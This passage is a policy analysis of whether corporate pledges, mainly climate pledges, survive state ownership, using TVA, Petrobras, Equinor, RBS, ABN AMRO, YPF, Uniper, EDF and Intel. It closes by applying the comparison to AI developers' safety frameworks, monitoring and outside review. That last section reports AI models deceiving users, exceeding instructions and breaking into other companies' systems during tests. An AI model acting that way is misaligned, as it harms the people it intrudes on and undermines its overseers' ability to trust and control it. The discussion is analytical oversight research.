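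An earlier dispute at TVA, in which President Trump asked for much the same thing as in 2026, helps to separate the two causes. In February 2019 he publicly urged the company not to rush into closing a coal unit at its Paradise plant in Kentucky. Three days later the board, which included several of his appointees, voted to close it. The unit was uncompetitive because gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat.

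By 2026 both the market and the board had changed, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more. Rising demand would probably have led to a delay under any board. The politics may explain why TVA reversed both closures together and pushed its exit from coal so far back.

The US government can also override a pledge made by a company it does not own. In May 2025, days before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the energy secretary ordered its private owner, Consumers Energy, to keep it running, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. Consumers Energy had kept its promise until then, but the secretary used an emergency power in federal law. This took more steps than at TVA, where the government needed only a vote by directors it had chosen. The secretary had to declare an emergency, issue a public order and renew it every 90 days, and opponents could challenge it in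 court.

### Does a pledge follow the government, the market or the managers?

The table compares what each government wanted with what private companies were doing. Where the two differed, the state-owned company's choice is more informative.

| Episode | What the government wanted | What private peers did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA, 2019 | Keep a coal unit open | Closed coal plants | Closed it |
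| Petrobras, 2023–24 | More investment, including in clean energy | Cut back on clean energy | Raised its low-carbon budget |
| Equinor, 2025–26 | Paris-aligned targets and high returns | Cut back on clean energy | Cut back on clean energy |
| Petrobras, late 2025 | Continued investment in clean energy | Cut back on clean energy | Reduced its low-carbon budget |
| TVA, 2026 | Keep coal plants open | Delayed some closures | Kept the plants open |

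In four of the five episodes, the company moved in the same direction as its private peers, and only Petrobras in 2023 and 2024 clearly went the other way. Five episodes at three energy companies are too few to establish a rule, and politics could explain the 2026 TVA episode equally well. But the episodes suggest that market conditions affect pledges more than they would if state companies simply followed the government. Hsu and colleagues' estimates of what happens after a change of government were too imprecise to settle the question.

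Governments had the most influence when they both cared about the result and changed the people in charge. Lula and Trump did both, although in 2019 Trump relied on public pressure. Norway expressed a preference but left the board alone. Because it attached no consequence to its written expectation, Equinor's managers had about as much freedom as they would have had at a private company. Whether this was respect for the board or neglect depends on how seriously the government meant the expectation.

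Managers had the most influence where governments left decisions to them. Equinor's managers proposed the new targets, and TVA's chief executive chose gas under a president who wanted something cleaner. In both cases the managers' plans matched what was profitable or cheap at the time, so it is hard to tell whether they acted on their own convictions or followed the market.

All three companies found it easier to keep promises that were cheap or not due for years than ones that required large investments soon. The same would be true of most private companies.

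### What slows a reversal?

Minority shareholders had little success at Equinor. They can submit proposals, embarrass the government and sell. Sarasin & Partners, a British investment firm, decided to sell its clients' 9.5 million shares after the retreat. It and other investors, together representing $1.3 trillion in assets, then wrote to Norway's financial regulator (Sarasin & Partners, *Request for Examination of Equinor ASA's Climate Claims*, 2025). None of this restored a target. When investors sell because a company has weakened its climate plan, fewer shareholders also remain to object.

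At Petrobras, private investors have had more effect, but mostly on financial decisions. In March 2024, directors backed by the government withheld an extraordinary dividend, and the shares fell by about 10% in a day. The next month, the government agreed to pay out half of it. Investors may therefore protect a pledge that raises their returns, but they can also make a government hesitate over one that costs them money.

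**Money already spent** seems to do more to keep a company from backing out. Equinor dropped its goal for renewable capacity, but most of its expected growth in electricity comes from projects it is already building. One is Empire Wind, off New York. Equinor had a contract to sell the power and had spent more than $2 billion when the Trump administration ordered it to stop work in April 2025. The administration lifted the order a month later, and Equinor resumed building. Dropping a 2030 target costs nothing, but abandoning Empire Wind would have meant losing most of the money already spent on it.

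Spending money on a project helps protect it from cancellation, even when it is the wrong project. *TVA broke law in building Kingston gas plant, court ruling finds* (Eggers, 2026) reports that TVA committed billions of dollars to gas infrastructure at Kingston years before it formally decided to build the plant. The gas plant was already well advanced by the time the board dropped the planned coal closure.

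Laws can slow a government down by making it follow a procedure. In September 2026 a federal court found "fundamental" errors in TVA's decision to build the Kingston gas plant and struck down both the decision and the environmental study behind it, according to *Court Rules TVA’s Decision to Build Kingston Gas Plant Broke Law* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued. The court ruled on whether TVA had properly considered the alternatives and did not order it to close the coal plant. TVA's 2021 climate goals gave the groups no grounds to sue.

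After the bribery scandal at Petrobras, Brazil passed a law in 2016 that kept recent party officials and campaign workers off the boards of state companies. Petrobras's own bylaws also require the government to compensate the company if it is made to pursue a public policy on terms that a private company would refuse. These rules make political control slower and more visible, but a Supreme Court judge suspended part of the law in March 2023, just as Lula's government was choosing new directors. The full court upheld the law in May 2024 but let the appointments made in the meantime stand.

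TVA's directors serve staggered five-year terms, so a new president should have to wait years for a majority. Trump dismissed directors before their terms ended, but the need for a quorum and Senate confirmation still delayed the coal decision until February 2026, about ten months after the first dismissals.

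## What happens to a pledge when the state takes over the company?

Equinor, Petrobras and TVA already had state owners when they made their climate pledges. A company that made its pledge before coming under state control is a closer test. Hsu and colleagues found that environmental scores rose slightly after governments bought large stakes, but checking whether a particular pledge survived requires the records of individual companies.

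Six companies had signed codes or set climate targets before their governments took or increased a stake in them. In 2008 Britain rescued the bank Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), and the Netherlands rescued the bank ABN AMRO. Argentina took control of the oil company YPF in 2012. Germany took over the energy company Uniper in 2022, and France bought the last private shares in the electricity company EDF in 2023. In 2025 the United States took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

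### What the banks had signed

The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard for banks that lend to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights* (Wright, 2011) notes that banks adopted them after campaigners severely criticised loans to industrial projects that harmed local people and the environment in developing countries. ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB drafted the text with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, according to *Banks sign up for responsible lending accord* (Sevastopulo, 2003). Ten banks, including RBS and ABN AMRO, adopted it on 4 June 2003. They had underwritten about $14.5 billion of project loans in 2002, according to IFC (2003). A 2006 revision required every member to report each year on how it applied the Principles.

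NatWest Group's *Equator Principles*, from the bank formerly called RBS, describes the procedure. Staff screen each project, usually with a questionnaire, and place it in category A, B or C. Category A projects could do serious harm, while category C projects should do little or none. An independent adviser assesses the project, the bank's specialists check whether it meets the Principles, and their findings go into the credit application.

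Suppose Estmark Power, the hypothetical electricity company, wants a loan to build a dam and will repay it by selling the dam's electricity. Because the dam would flood a valley where people live, the bank would probably place it in category A and ask how Estmark had consulted the residents. If Estmark refused to consult anyone, the bank should refuse the loan. But if Estmark borrowed for its general business and spent some of the money on the dam, the Principles would not apply. The Principles also don't forbid any type of project, so a bank can finance a coal mine or a gas terminal as long as the borrower follows the procedure.

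### RBS and an owner that stood back

The British government rescued RBS in October 2008, and a year later it owned 70% of its shares. It intended to sell them eventually. It held them through UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company it told to act like any other commercial shareholder and to stay out of individual lending decisions.

RBS remained a member of the Equator Principles, and its membership page, *NatWest Group Plc (2025)*, still gives 4 June 2003 as the signing date. RBS also stayed in the UN Global Compact, which it had joined in October 2003. The Compact lists reports from the bank in every year from 2009 to 2012 and from 2016 to 2022, but none in 2013 or 2015. These gaps may have nothing to do with state ownership, since RBS also went more than two years without a listed report after joining as a private bank, until January 2006.

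The bank also made new promises under state ownership. In September 2019 it became a founding signatory of the UN's Principles for Responsible Banking, according to NatWest Group's *Engaging with sustainability initiatives*. Five months later it promised to at least halve the climate impact of its lending by 2030.

The government's reasoning is unusually well documented because campaigners took it to court. In 2009 People & Planet, a student campaign group, asked the High Court to review the hands-off policy. It argued that RBS lent more than other banks to businesses that damaged the climate or neglected human rights, and wanted the government to use its 70% stake to stop this. The Treasury did not accept that RBS differed from other banks in this way.

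Sales's ruling *The Queen on the application of People and Planet v HM Treasury* (2009) quotes the Treasury's reasoning. Officials conceded that pushing RBS to do more than was commercially sensible could make a "limited contribution" to cutting emissions. But they thought it might weaken a bank the state had just rescued, put off investors who would later buy the shares, and conflict with the directors' legal duty to all shareholders. They preferred regulation of the whole industry, because pressure from the government as shareholder would affect only RBS and Lloyds, the other bank in which it held a large stake. People & Planet pointed out that the government was not proposing any such regulation.

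The judge refused to let the case go ahead. He held that the Treasury had wide discretion over how to manage its shares, and noted that minority shareholders might sue if the government's policies reduced the value of their shares. The campaigners said they would appeal, according to Platform's *High Court decision* (2009). The Independent's *RBS bailout faces legal attack thanks to bank's lending record* reports that they later brought a second challenge, over a further £25 billion of public money for RBS.

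The Treasury did allow UKFI to press for policies "at least as advanced as those of other major banks". It expected UKFI to step in if RBS's policies were worse than its competitors' and this was reducing the value of the shares. Under this approach, the state gives a pledge some protection while competitors keep theirs. If all the competitors abandon the code, a commercially minded owner has little reason to hold its own bank to it.

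In March 2024, four competitors, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, disappeared from the list of signatories to the Equator Principles. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reports that the banks' spokespeople said the Principles would continue to inform their work. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that the banks left after the group changed its governance and its rules for signatories. Barclays, HSBC and Deutsche Bank stayed, according to Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024).

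NatWest stayed too. The UK government still held just under 30% of it, but private European banks made the same choice, so location explains the pattern better than ownership does. Citi's history also fits this explanation. The US government took about a third of the bank in 2009 and had sold its stake by the end of 2010. Citi remained a signatory throughout that period and left more than 13 years after the sale.

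The British government sold its last NatWest shares in May 2025. That year the bank applied the Equator Principles to 45 project loans, up from 28 in 2024. Three were for oil and gas projects in category A, including two new units at the Rio Grande gas export terminal in Texas. Equator Principles' *NatWest Group Plc (2024)* lists no oil or gas projects for the previous year. One year's deals can't show that the government's exit caused the change, and the Principles would have allowed these loans whether or not the government still held shares.

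### ABN AMRO's signature starts again

ABN AMRO had a strong reputation for sustainability before its rescue. In 2005 it had its own business principles and policies for particular industries, and ranked second on the Dow Jones Sustainability index, according to SOMO's *Company Profile ABN AMRO* (2005). But its pledge is harder to trace than RBS's because new owners broke up the bank.

ABN AMRO signed the Equator Principles in 2003. RBS, Fortis and Santander bought the bank together in October 2007. A year later the Dutch state rescued Fortis's Dutch bank and acquired its 34% share of the consortium, according to ABN AMRO. In February 2010 most of the businesses the state had bought moved to a new legal company, which took the name ABN AMRO Bank. The old company, which had signed the Principles, became RBS N.V.

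Fortis had adopted the Equator Principles as a group in February 2006. Its Dutch bank, by then state-owned, adopted them separately on 3 August 2009, according to Industrial Bank's *71 Banks Have Committed to the Adopt the Equator Principles* (2009). It merged with the new ABN AMRO in 2010. The membership page, Equator Principles' *ABN Amro (2025)*, gives ABN AMRO's signing date as 3 August 2009, so the merged bank seems to have kept the Fortis bank's membership rather than ABN AMRO's from 2003.

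This is slightly better evidence of persistence than the RBS record, because the Dutch bank had to sign, whereas RBS stayed a member by default. The Dutch bank signed less than a year after the rescue, when it had plenty of more urgent problems. But the record doesn't show whether Dutch ministers had any part in the decision.

The episode also shows that a pledge can be lost for reasons that have little to do with what the new owner wants. A code binds the legal entity that signed it, so if a government buys only part of a company, or moves the business into a new one, the pledge can stay with the old company without anyone deciding to drop it.

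ABN AMRO has continued to report. It applied the Principles to nine project loans in 2019 and 14 in 2025, and says it will not lend to clients who are unwilling or unable to comply. It named ten of the 14 projects and kept the other four confidential under the standard's disclosure rules. ABN AMRO's *Creating Positive Impact* describes how the bank also helped start a code on ship recycling with ING and NIBC, two banks under private control. The Dutch state still held a majority of ABN AMRO at the time.

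### YPF keeps reporting, late at first

Argentina took over YPF to change what the company did. The government accused Repsol, the Spanish company that controlled YPF, of investing too little in Argentine oil and gas. The expropriation bill made self-sufficiency in oil and gas a national priority (Cámara de Diputados, 2012). Congress passed it on 3 May 2012, taking 51% of YPF from Repsol.

YPF had joined the UN Global Compact in October 2005, under Repsol. The Global Compact lists four reports from YPF between June 2007 and September 2010, but none in 2009 or 2011. YPF also published its own social responsibility reports, and the *Informe de Responsabilidad Social 2010* describes a first attempt to bring them closer to international standards.

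YPF's lapse in Compact reporting began before the takeover, and the new managers ended it. On 30 August 2012, almost two years after its last report, YPF asked the Compact for more time. Members that missed two deadlines in a row risked expulsion, so the request may have saved YPF's membership. The report arrived in December, and the Compact graded it "Learner", the lowest level. Its financial accounts for 2011 were also late, according to El Cronista's *YPF aprobó balances de la gestión Eskenazi y prometió distribuir ganancias*, which suggests that the Compact report was delayed by general disruption rather than indifference to the code.

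For the next five years YPF asked for an extension before every report. Its reports then improved, and the UN Global Compact graded all four from 2018 to 2021 "Advanced". By 2026 YPF had reported under four Argentine presidents with very different politics, and the Compact listed it as active, with its next report due in July 2027. Repsol, a private company, also kept reporting after it lost YPF, so comparing the two gives no sign that state ownership helped or hurt.

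YPF's *Sustainability report 2020* also serves as its Compact report. The company's *Reporte de sustentabilidad 2025* draws on the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, and an outside auditor gave limited assurance on selected figures.

YPF set its climate goals after the takeover. It aims to end routine flaring in oil and gas production by 2030 and to reach net-zero operational emissions by 2050, a goal it links to the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter. It repeated both goals in its 2025 report, two years into the presidency of Javier Milei, who had called global warming a socialist lie. Neither goal limits how much oil or gas YPF produces. The company plans to expand production from Vaca Muerta, a huge shale formation, and to export much more gas.

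YPF's operational emissions fell by 14% in 2025, to 9.8 million tonnes. But it has been selling its older oilfields, and estimates that these sales reduce its emissions by about 3 million tonnes in total. If the buyers run the fields the same way, those emissions continue and count toward the buyers' totals instead.

### Uniper between its pledges, the law and Brussels

Uniper's climate record has three sources that are easy to confuse: the company's own pledges, national laws, and the European Commission's conditions for approving state aid.

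In March 2020 Uniper promised to make its European power generation carbon neutral by 2035 (Smith, *Uniper to aim for climate-neutral power generation*). Europe Beyond Coal objected in *Uniper confirms non-compliance with Paris goals in new climate-neutrality strategy* (2020) that the plan closed almost no coal plants earlier than national laws already required. That December Uniper's parent, the Finnish energy company Fortum, set a target of making the whole group carbon neutral by 2050. It also promised to cut emissions from European generation by at least half between 2019 and 2030, according to S&P Global (2020). Uniper nevertheless sought compensation from the Netherlands for a law banning coal power from 2030.

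Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, and Uniper had to buy replacement gas at prices it could not afford. The German government provided up to €34.5 billion and came to own about 98.6% of the company, according to IEA's *Capital injection and nationalisation of Uniper SE*.

#### What the Commission required

The Commission approved the rescue in December 2022, on conditions meant to protect competition. Uniper had to sell several businesses by the end of 2026, including its Datteln 4 coal plant, its German district heating business and its stake in the Russian power company Unipro, according to OSW's *EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023). Germany had to reduce its stake in Uniper to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028, as RTÉ reported. None of these conditions required Uniper to adopt or keep a climate target.

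#### What Uniper promised afterwards

In August 2023, under state ownership, Uniper said it would invest €8 billion in cleaner energy, stop burning coal for power by 2029 and make 80% of its generating capacity zero-carbon by 2030. Its chief executive said the plan was part of preparing the company to return to the market, according to Eckert and More. Uniper also moved its date for group-wide carbon neutrality from 2050 to 2040. It kept the 2035 date for emissions from its own operations, according to Industry & Energy's *Uniper unveils Climate Transition Plan*.

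The coal target is less ambitious than it sounds. Uniper's *Climate action* says that the company will leave coal eight years earlier than planned, but notes that this assumes the sale of the Datteln 4 coal plant, which the Commission required. The sale would remove the plant's emissions from Uniper's accounts, but a new owner could keep burning coal there for years after Uniper had met its target, because German law allows coal plants to run until as late as 2038.

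National law also makes it hard to judge Uniper's conduct. In 2020 Uniper planned to close its Ratcliffe coal plant in England by 2025, and it did so on 30 September 2024. British law banned coal power from the next day, so Uniper would have had to close the plant whoever owned the company.

The rescue did have one clear effect on Uniper's conduct. Uniper had taken its claim over the Dutch coal ban to international arbitration, and the rescue agreement of July 2022 required it to withdraw. Demanding compensation for a law that would cut emissions doesn't technically break a promise to cut them, but it works against the promise's purpose. The German government was able to stop this before it owned most of the shares because Uniper needed government money.

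#### What RWE did

In 2020 RWE, a large private competitor in Germany, set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2040, and in October 2022 it agreed with the government to bring its coal exit forward to 2030. Uniper's new dates brought it roughly into line with RWE. Both companies also slowed their investment when conditions worsened. In August 2024 Uniper pushed part of its €8 billion programme into the early 2030s, and in 2025 RWE cut billions of euros from the investment it had planned through 2030.

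The takeover also changed which power plants Uniper counted. Its generating capacity fell by more than 30% between 2021 and 2022 as its Russian plants left the accounts, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Uniper*, which ranked the company 30th of 68 after the takeover. A fall in the company's total emissions over this period is therefore weak evidence of how it ran the plants it kept.

### EDF's pledge suits its owner

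France already owned about 84% of EDF when it completed its purchase of the remaining shares in June 2023, for nearly €10 billion. Because the state already controlled the company, the buyout can show whether a pledge survives the loss of the last private shareholders, but not whether it survives a move from private to state control.

EDF committed in 2020 to reaching net zero by 2050, and its shareholders voted on its climate plan in 2022. It kept the 2050 goal after the buyout and has since tightened its 2030 targets. Iberdrola, a private Spanish electricity company, also kept its goal of net zero by 2040, so it was not unusual for a company that already produced mostly low-carbon electricity to keep its goal.

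A French law, separate from EDF's pledge, restricted coal plant emissions starting in 2022, and the government loosened the restriction during the energy crisis. The Commission attached no list of conditions like the one for Uniper. The state's money went to EDF's departing shareholders, not to rescuing the company.

The fall in EDF's emissions after the buyout also had little to do with ownership. Corrosion had forced many of its reactors to shut, and its French nuclear output was only 279 terawatt hours in 2022. By 2024 output had recovered to 362 terawatt hours, which reduced the need for gas.

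France wanted full control partly so that EDF could build new reactors, which fits well with a net-zero pledge. But the government has put its own goals ahead of the company's when the two conflicted. In January 2022 it ordered EDF to sell more cheap electricity to its competitors to hold down bills, which cost EDF about €8 billion. Private shareholders objected to that order. Since the buyout, EDF has had no private shareholders to object to such orders or vote on the climate plan, although it still publishes detailed reports for its bondholders.

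### Intel and a passive tenth

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Intel had promised to use only renewable electricity by 2030 and to reach net-zero operational emissions by 2040. The deal's published terms did not address these goals, and no change to either goal can be traced to the stake.

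Intel changed some of its public commitments in early 2025, before the deal gave the government a shareholding, so the shareholding can't explain the change. Intel removed some of the language about diversity and inclusion from its annual report. Google, Disney and other companies in which the government owned no shares did much the same. Political pressure may well explain the change, since President Trump had begun attacking diversity programmes as soon as he took office.

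When the government became a shareholder in Intel, it also removed the construction milestones that the company had to reach to receive payments under its earlier grant agreement. This shows that buying shares can lead a government to relax conditions it had set itself. The milestones were terms of a contract, however, so their removal doesn't show what happens to a voluntary code.

### How much can six companies show?

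The table lists what happened in each case. "Kept" means the company stayed in the code or repeated the target, whether or not its conduct matched the pledge.

| Company | Pledge before | State's stake | Afterwards | Who decided | Private peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS | Equator Principles, Global Compact | 70% in 2009 | Kept, with two years missing from its Compact reports | The bank, under a hands-off policy | Barclays stayed in the Principles; four US banks left in 2024 |
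| ABN AMRO | Equator Principles | All of the Dutch business | State-owned Fortis bank signed in 2009, before the merger | Apparently the bank | Barclays and HSBC stayed |
| YPF | Global Compact | 51% | Kept, with late reports until 2017 | New managers under a state-controlled board | Repsol kept reporting |
| Uniper | Neutral European generation by 2035, whole group by 2050 | About 98.6% | Kept; group date moved to 2040, but investment slowed | Uniper, with asset sales set by the Commission | RWE set similar dates and also slowed investment |
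| EDF | Net zero by 2050 | From 84% to 100% | Kept | EDF, under a supportive owner | Iberdrola kept its goal |
| Intel | Renewable electricity by 2030, net-zero operations by 2040 | 9.9% | No change traceable to the stake | Intel | Others also cut diversity language |

None of the six companies is known to have dropped its main pledge because the state took a stake. This is some evidence against the fear that a new state owner will quickly drop a company's pledges, but the sample is very small. The state holds only a minority of Intel, which leaves five takeovers. If takeovers ended 30% of pledges, all five companies would still keep theirs about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). These five are also well-known companies with good public records, so they may not be typical.

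Two of the companies were already under state control before the takeovers. The French state owned most of EDF, and the Finnish state owned just over half of Uniper's parent, Fortum, so Germany's purchase of Uniper replaced one state owner with another. Only the two banks and YPF moved from private to state control.

Both governments took control of the banks during a financial crisis and planned to sell them again. A government that plans to sell a bank wants it to look normal to investors, which in 2009 meant belonging to the Equator Principles. An owner that plans to stay for decades would have less reason to care what investors think. Of the three governments, only Argentina's bought a private company to keep it, and YPF's main pledge at the time was to file a report.

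Most of the pledges took little money or work to keep. RBS's became easier to keep in 2010, when the bank sold much of its project lending business and had fewer loans to check. Uniper's investment programme was expensive, and the company slowed it down. The evidence from the other companies is mostly about joining codes and reporting.

The pledges also rarely conflicted with the government's reasons for buying the company. Britain wanted RBS to be stable and saleable, Argentina wanted more oil and gas from YPF, and France wanted new reactors from EDF. Each company could do what its government wanted without breaking its code.

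The closest case to a direct conflict was Heyden, a German coal plant that Uniper had taken off the market at the end of 2020 as part of its planned closures. In August 2022, with Russian gas running short, the German government allowed reserve coal plants to return, and Uniper started selling Heyden's electricity again. RWE, a private competitor, also brought back coal units that autumn. Germany had agreed to rescue Uniper but did not yet control it, so the energy crisis better explains Heyden's return than the change of owner does.

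## Does the record apply to AI safety frameworks?

The six takeovers tested pledges about reporting, lending and emissions, but none tested a promise to hold back a dangerous product. Private AI developers have already revised their safety frameworks under pressure, so any prediction about state ownership has to start from those revisions.

### What the frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out the thresholds above which they would consider their models' risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

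The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds for stronger safeguards:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could stand in for the few experts who are able to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely.
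- Models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or automation has sped up AI research so much that one year brings two years' progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks every developer should do. It does not guarantee that it will meet this industry-wide standard. For models that could help amateurs make weapons, its own plans include blocking dangerous requests with software and rewarding people who find ways around it.

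Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the directors.

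OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

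Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI said it was still working towards full "safety cases" like those in aviation.

### What the law now requires

Some of what AI safety frameworks cover is no longer voluntary. The frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to show compliance.

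Both laws leave developers a lot of freedom to choose their own thresholds. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can lawfully replace that framework with a weaker one if it publishes and explains the change.

Both companies also address these laws in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic handles legal requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its promises about when to delay a model remain largely voluntary.

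A government that bought a developer would take on its legal duties, but those duties might not bind the government for long. American states generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. State laws and the AI Act would therefore protect a framework less if the developer became part of the government.

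### How private developers have treated their frameworks

Anthropic, a privately controlled company, weakened its central promise. In 2023 it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it released a new version that dropped the unconditional commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

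Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to keep it, acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

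Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models at the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. In that case, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good.

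If a careless competitor is two months behind, Anthropic has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful. Neither promise then applies, even though this is where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, which leaves the decision open.

The argument about competitors is serious. The British Treasury took a similar line at RBS, wanting the bank to keep up with its competitors but not go much further. Anthropic's rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and plans for outside review. Anthropic therefore promised more reporting while weakening its promise about conduct, and state-owned companies have also found reporting the easiest promise to keep.

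OpenAI, by contrast, has accepted expensive delays. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

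In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

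This is good evidence that a private developer will sometimes apply a safety standard even when doing so is to its disadvantage, but weaker evidence that OpenAI kept a published promise, because the Preparedness Framework is mainly about dangerous capabilities and OpenAI had said in August that it needed a broader approach. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

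A state-owned developer that rewrote its framework would be doing what Anthropic did. If it never delayed a model, it would be doing worse than OpenAI, which has delayed at least one.

### How similar are frameworks to the other codes?

#### Can outsiders see whether the company complies?

Satellites can detect a gas flare, but outsiders have no similar way to see whether a developer tested an unreleased model or ignored the results. The frameworks are like the Global Compact in this way, since its members describe their own conduct. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were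 right. The history of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, suggests that developers' conduct will depend heavily on checks like these.

However, AI developers have begun to allow closer inspection than companies faced under the Compact. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If this continues, the Compact will be a poor guide to how AI developers behave.

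State ownership could make independent review harder to arrange. Anthropic bars outside reviewers that have a financial interest in the company, so if the US government owned shares in Anthropic, a federal testing agency would arguably no longer qualify.

#### Does the state want the restricted product?

Norway, Brazil and Argentina all wanted their state-owned companies to produce oil, and the climate pledges that lasted at those companies did not limit production. Governments may want advanced AI just as much. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review, the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed in early 2026 over military uses of AI. Anthropic sets limits on use mainly in a usage policy separate from its safety framework, but a safety framework that slowed training could cause the same kind of conflict.

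The comparison with oil fails because a government that owns an oil company usually wants to sell the oil, but a government may want to keep a powerful AI model away from other people. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hardly any government wants amateurs to get help with biological weapons.

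A state owner might therefore have its own reasons to keep a framework's safeguards against misuse by the public, but less reason to keep rules that delay training or stop its own agencies from using a model.

#### How much secrecy applies?

Anthropic may omit information from a public Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions, although it must disclose that it has done so. Outside reviewers see more than the public, but Anthropic can still withhold what the law forbids it to share. For example, if a government classified the results of a test of a model's ability to attack power grids, Anthropic could redact that section for the public and for any reviewer without a security clearance and still comply with its own policy.

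The national oil companies that publish almost nothing are a precedent for this. Secrecy has also grown at Anthropic, which is privately controlled. It used to promise unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees.

Secret government programmes can also have checks that a secretive oil company lacks, such as review by legislators and inspectors with security clearances. But these reviewers belong to the same state that would own the developer, and outsiders would have to take their word for what they found.

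#### How much does the company depend on foreigners?

Leading AI developers sell to customers around the world, and Anthropic has also raised money from foreign investors, including GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In these respects they resemble Equinor more than TVA. State oil companies with large foreign operations scored higher in the IEA's assessment, so foreign customers and investors might help keep a state-owned developer reporting. Better reporting may not lead to better conduct, though, since Hsu and colleagues found that foreign sales made little difference to the environmental scores of listed state-owned companies.

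Foreign customers may also have less bargaining power in AI. A refiner that distrusts one oil company can buy similar crude from another, but only a few developers make the most capable models. And a government can reduce a developer's dependence on foreign customers by restricting exports or becoming its main customer.

#### How expensive is compliance?

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A written report costs far less. If AI developers behave like the energy companies in the record, they will keep publishing reports for longer than they keep paying for monitoring or accepting delays.

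But an energy company that drops a wind power target seldom suffers direct harm. A developer that cuts its monitoring may find that one of its models has broken into another company's systems, as several models have during tests. That risk gives any owner a selfish reason to pay for some safeguards.

A government could also afford the extra chips more easily than most private owners could. It would find a long pause harder to accept if it believed a rival country would use the time to catch up.

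### Which forms of ownership give the state control?

In the Lawfare article *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) considers separately which forms of ownership share out AI's financial gains and which strengthen public oversight. A government could receive half of a developer's profits and have no say over the developer's safety framework. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the framework after consulting the Trust, so control depends mainly on who chooses the directors.

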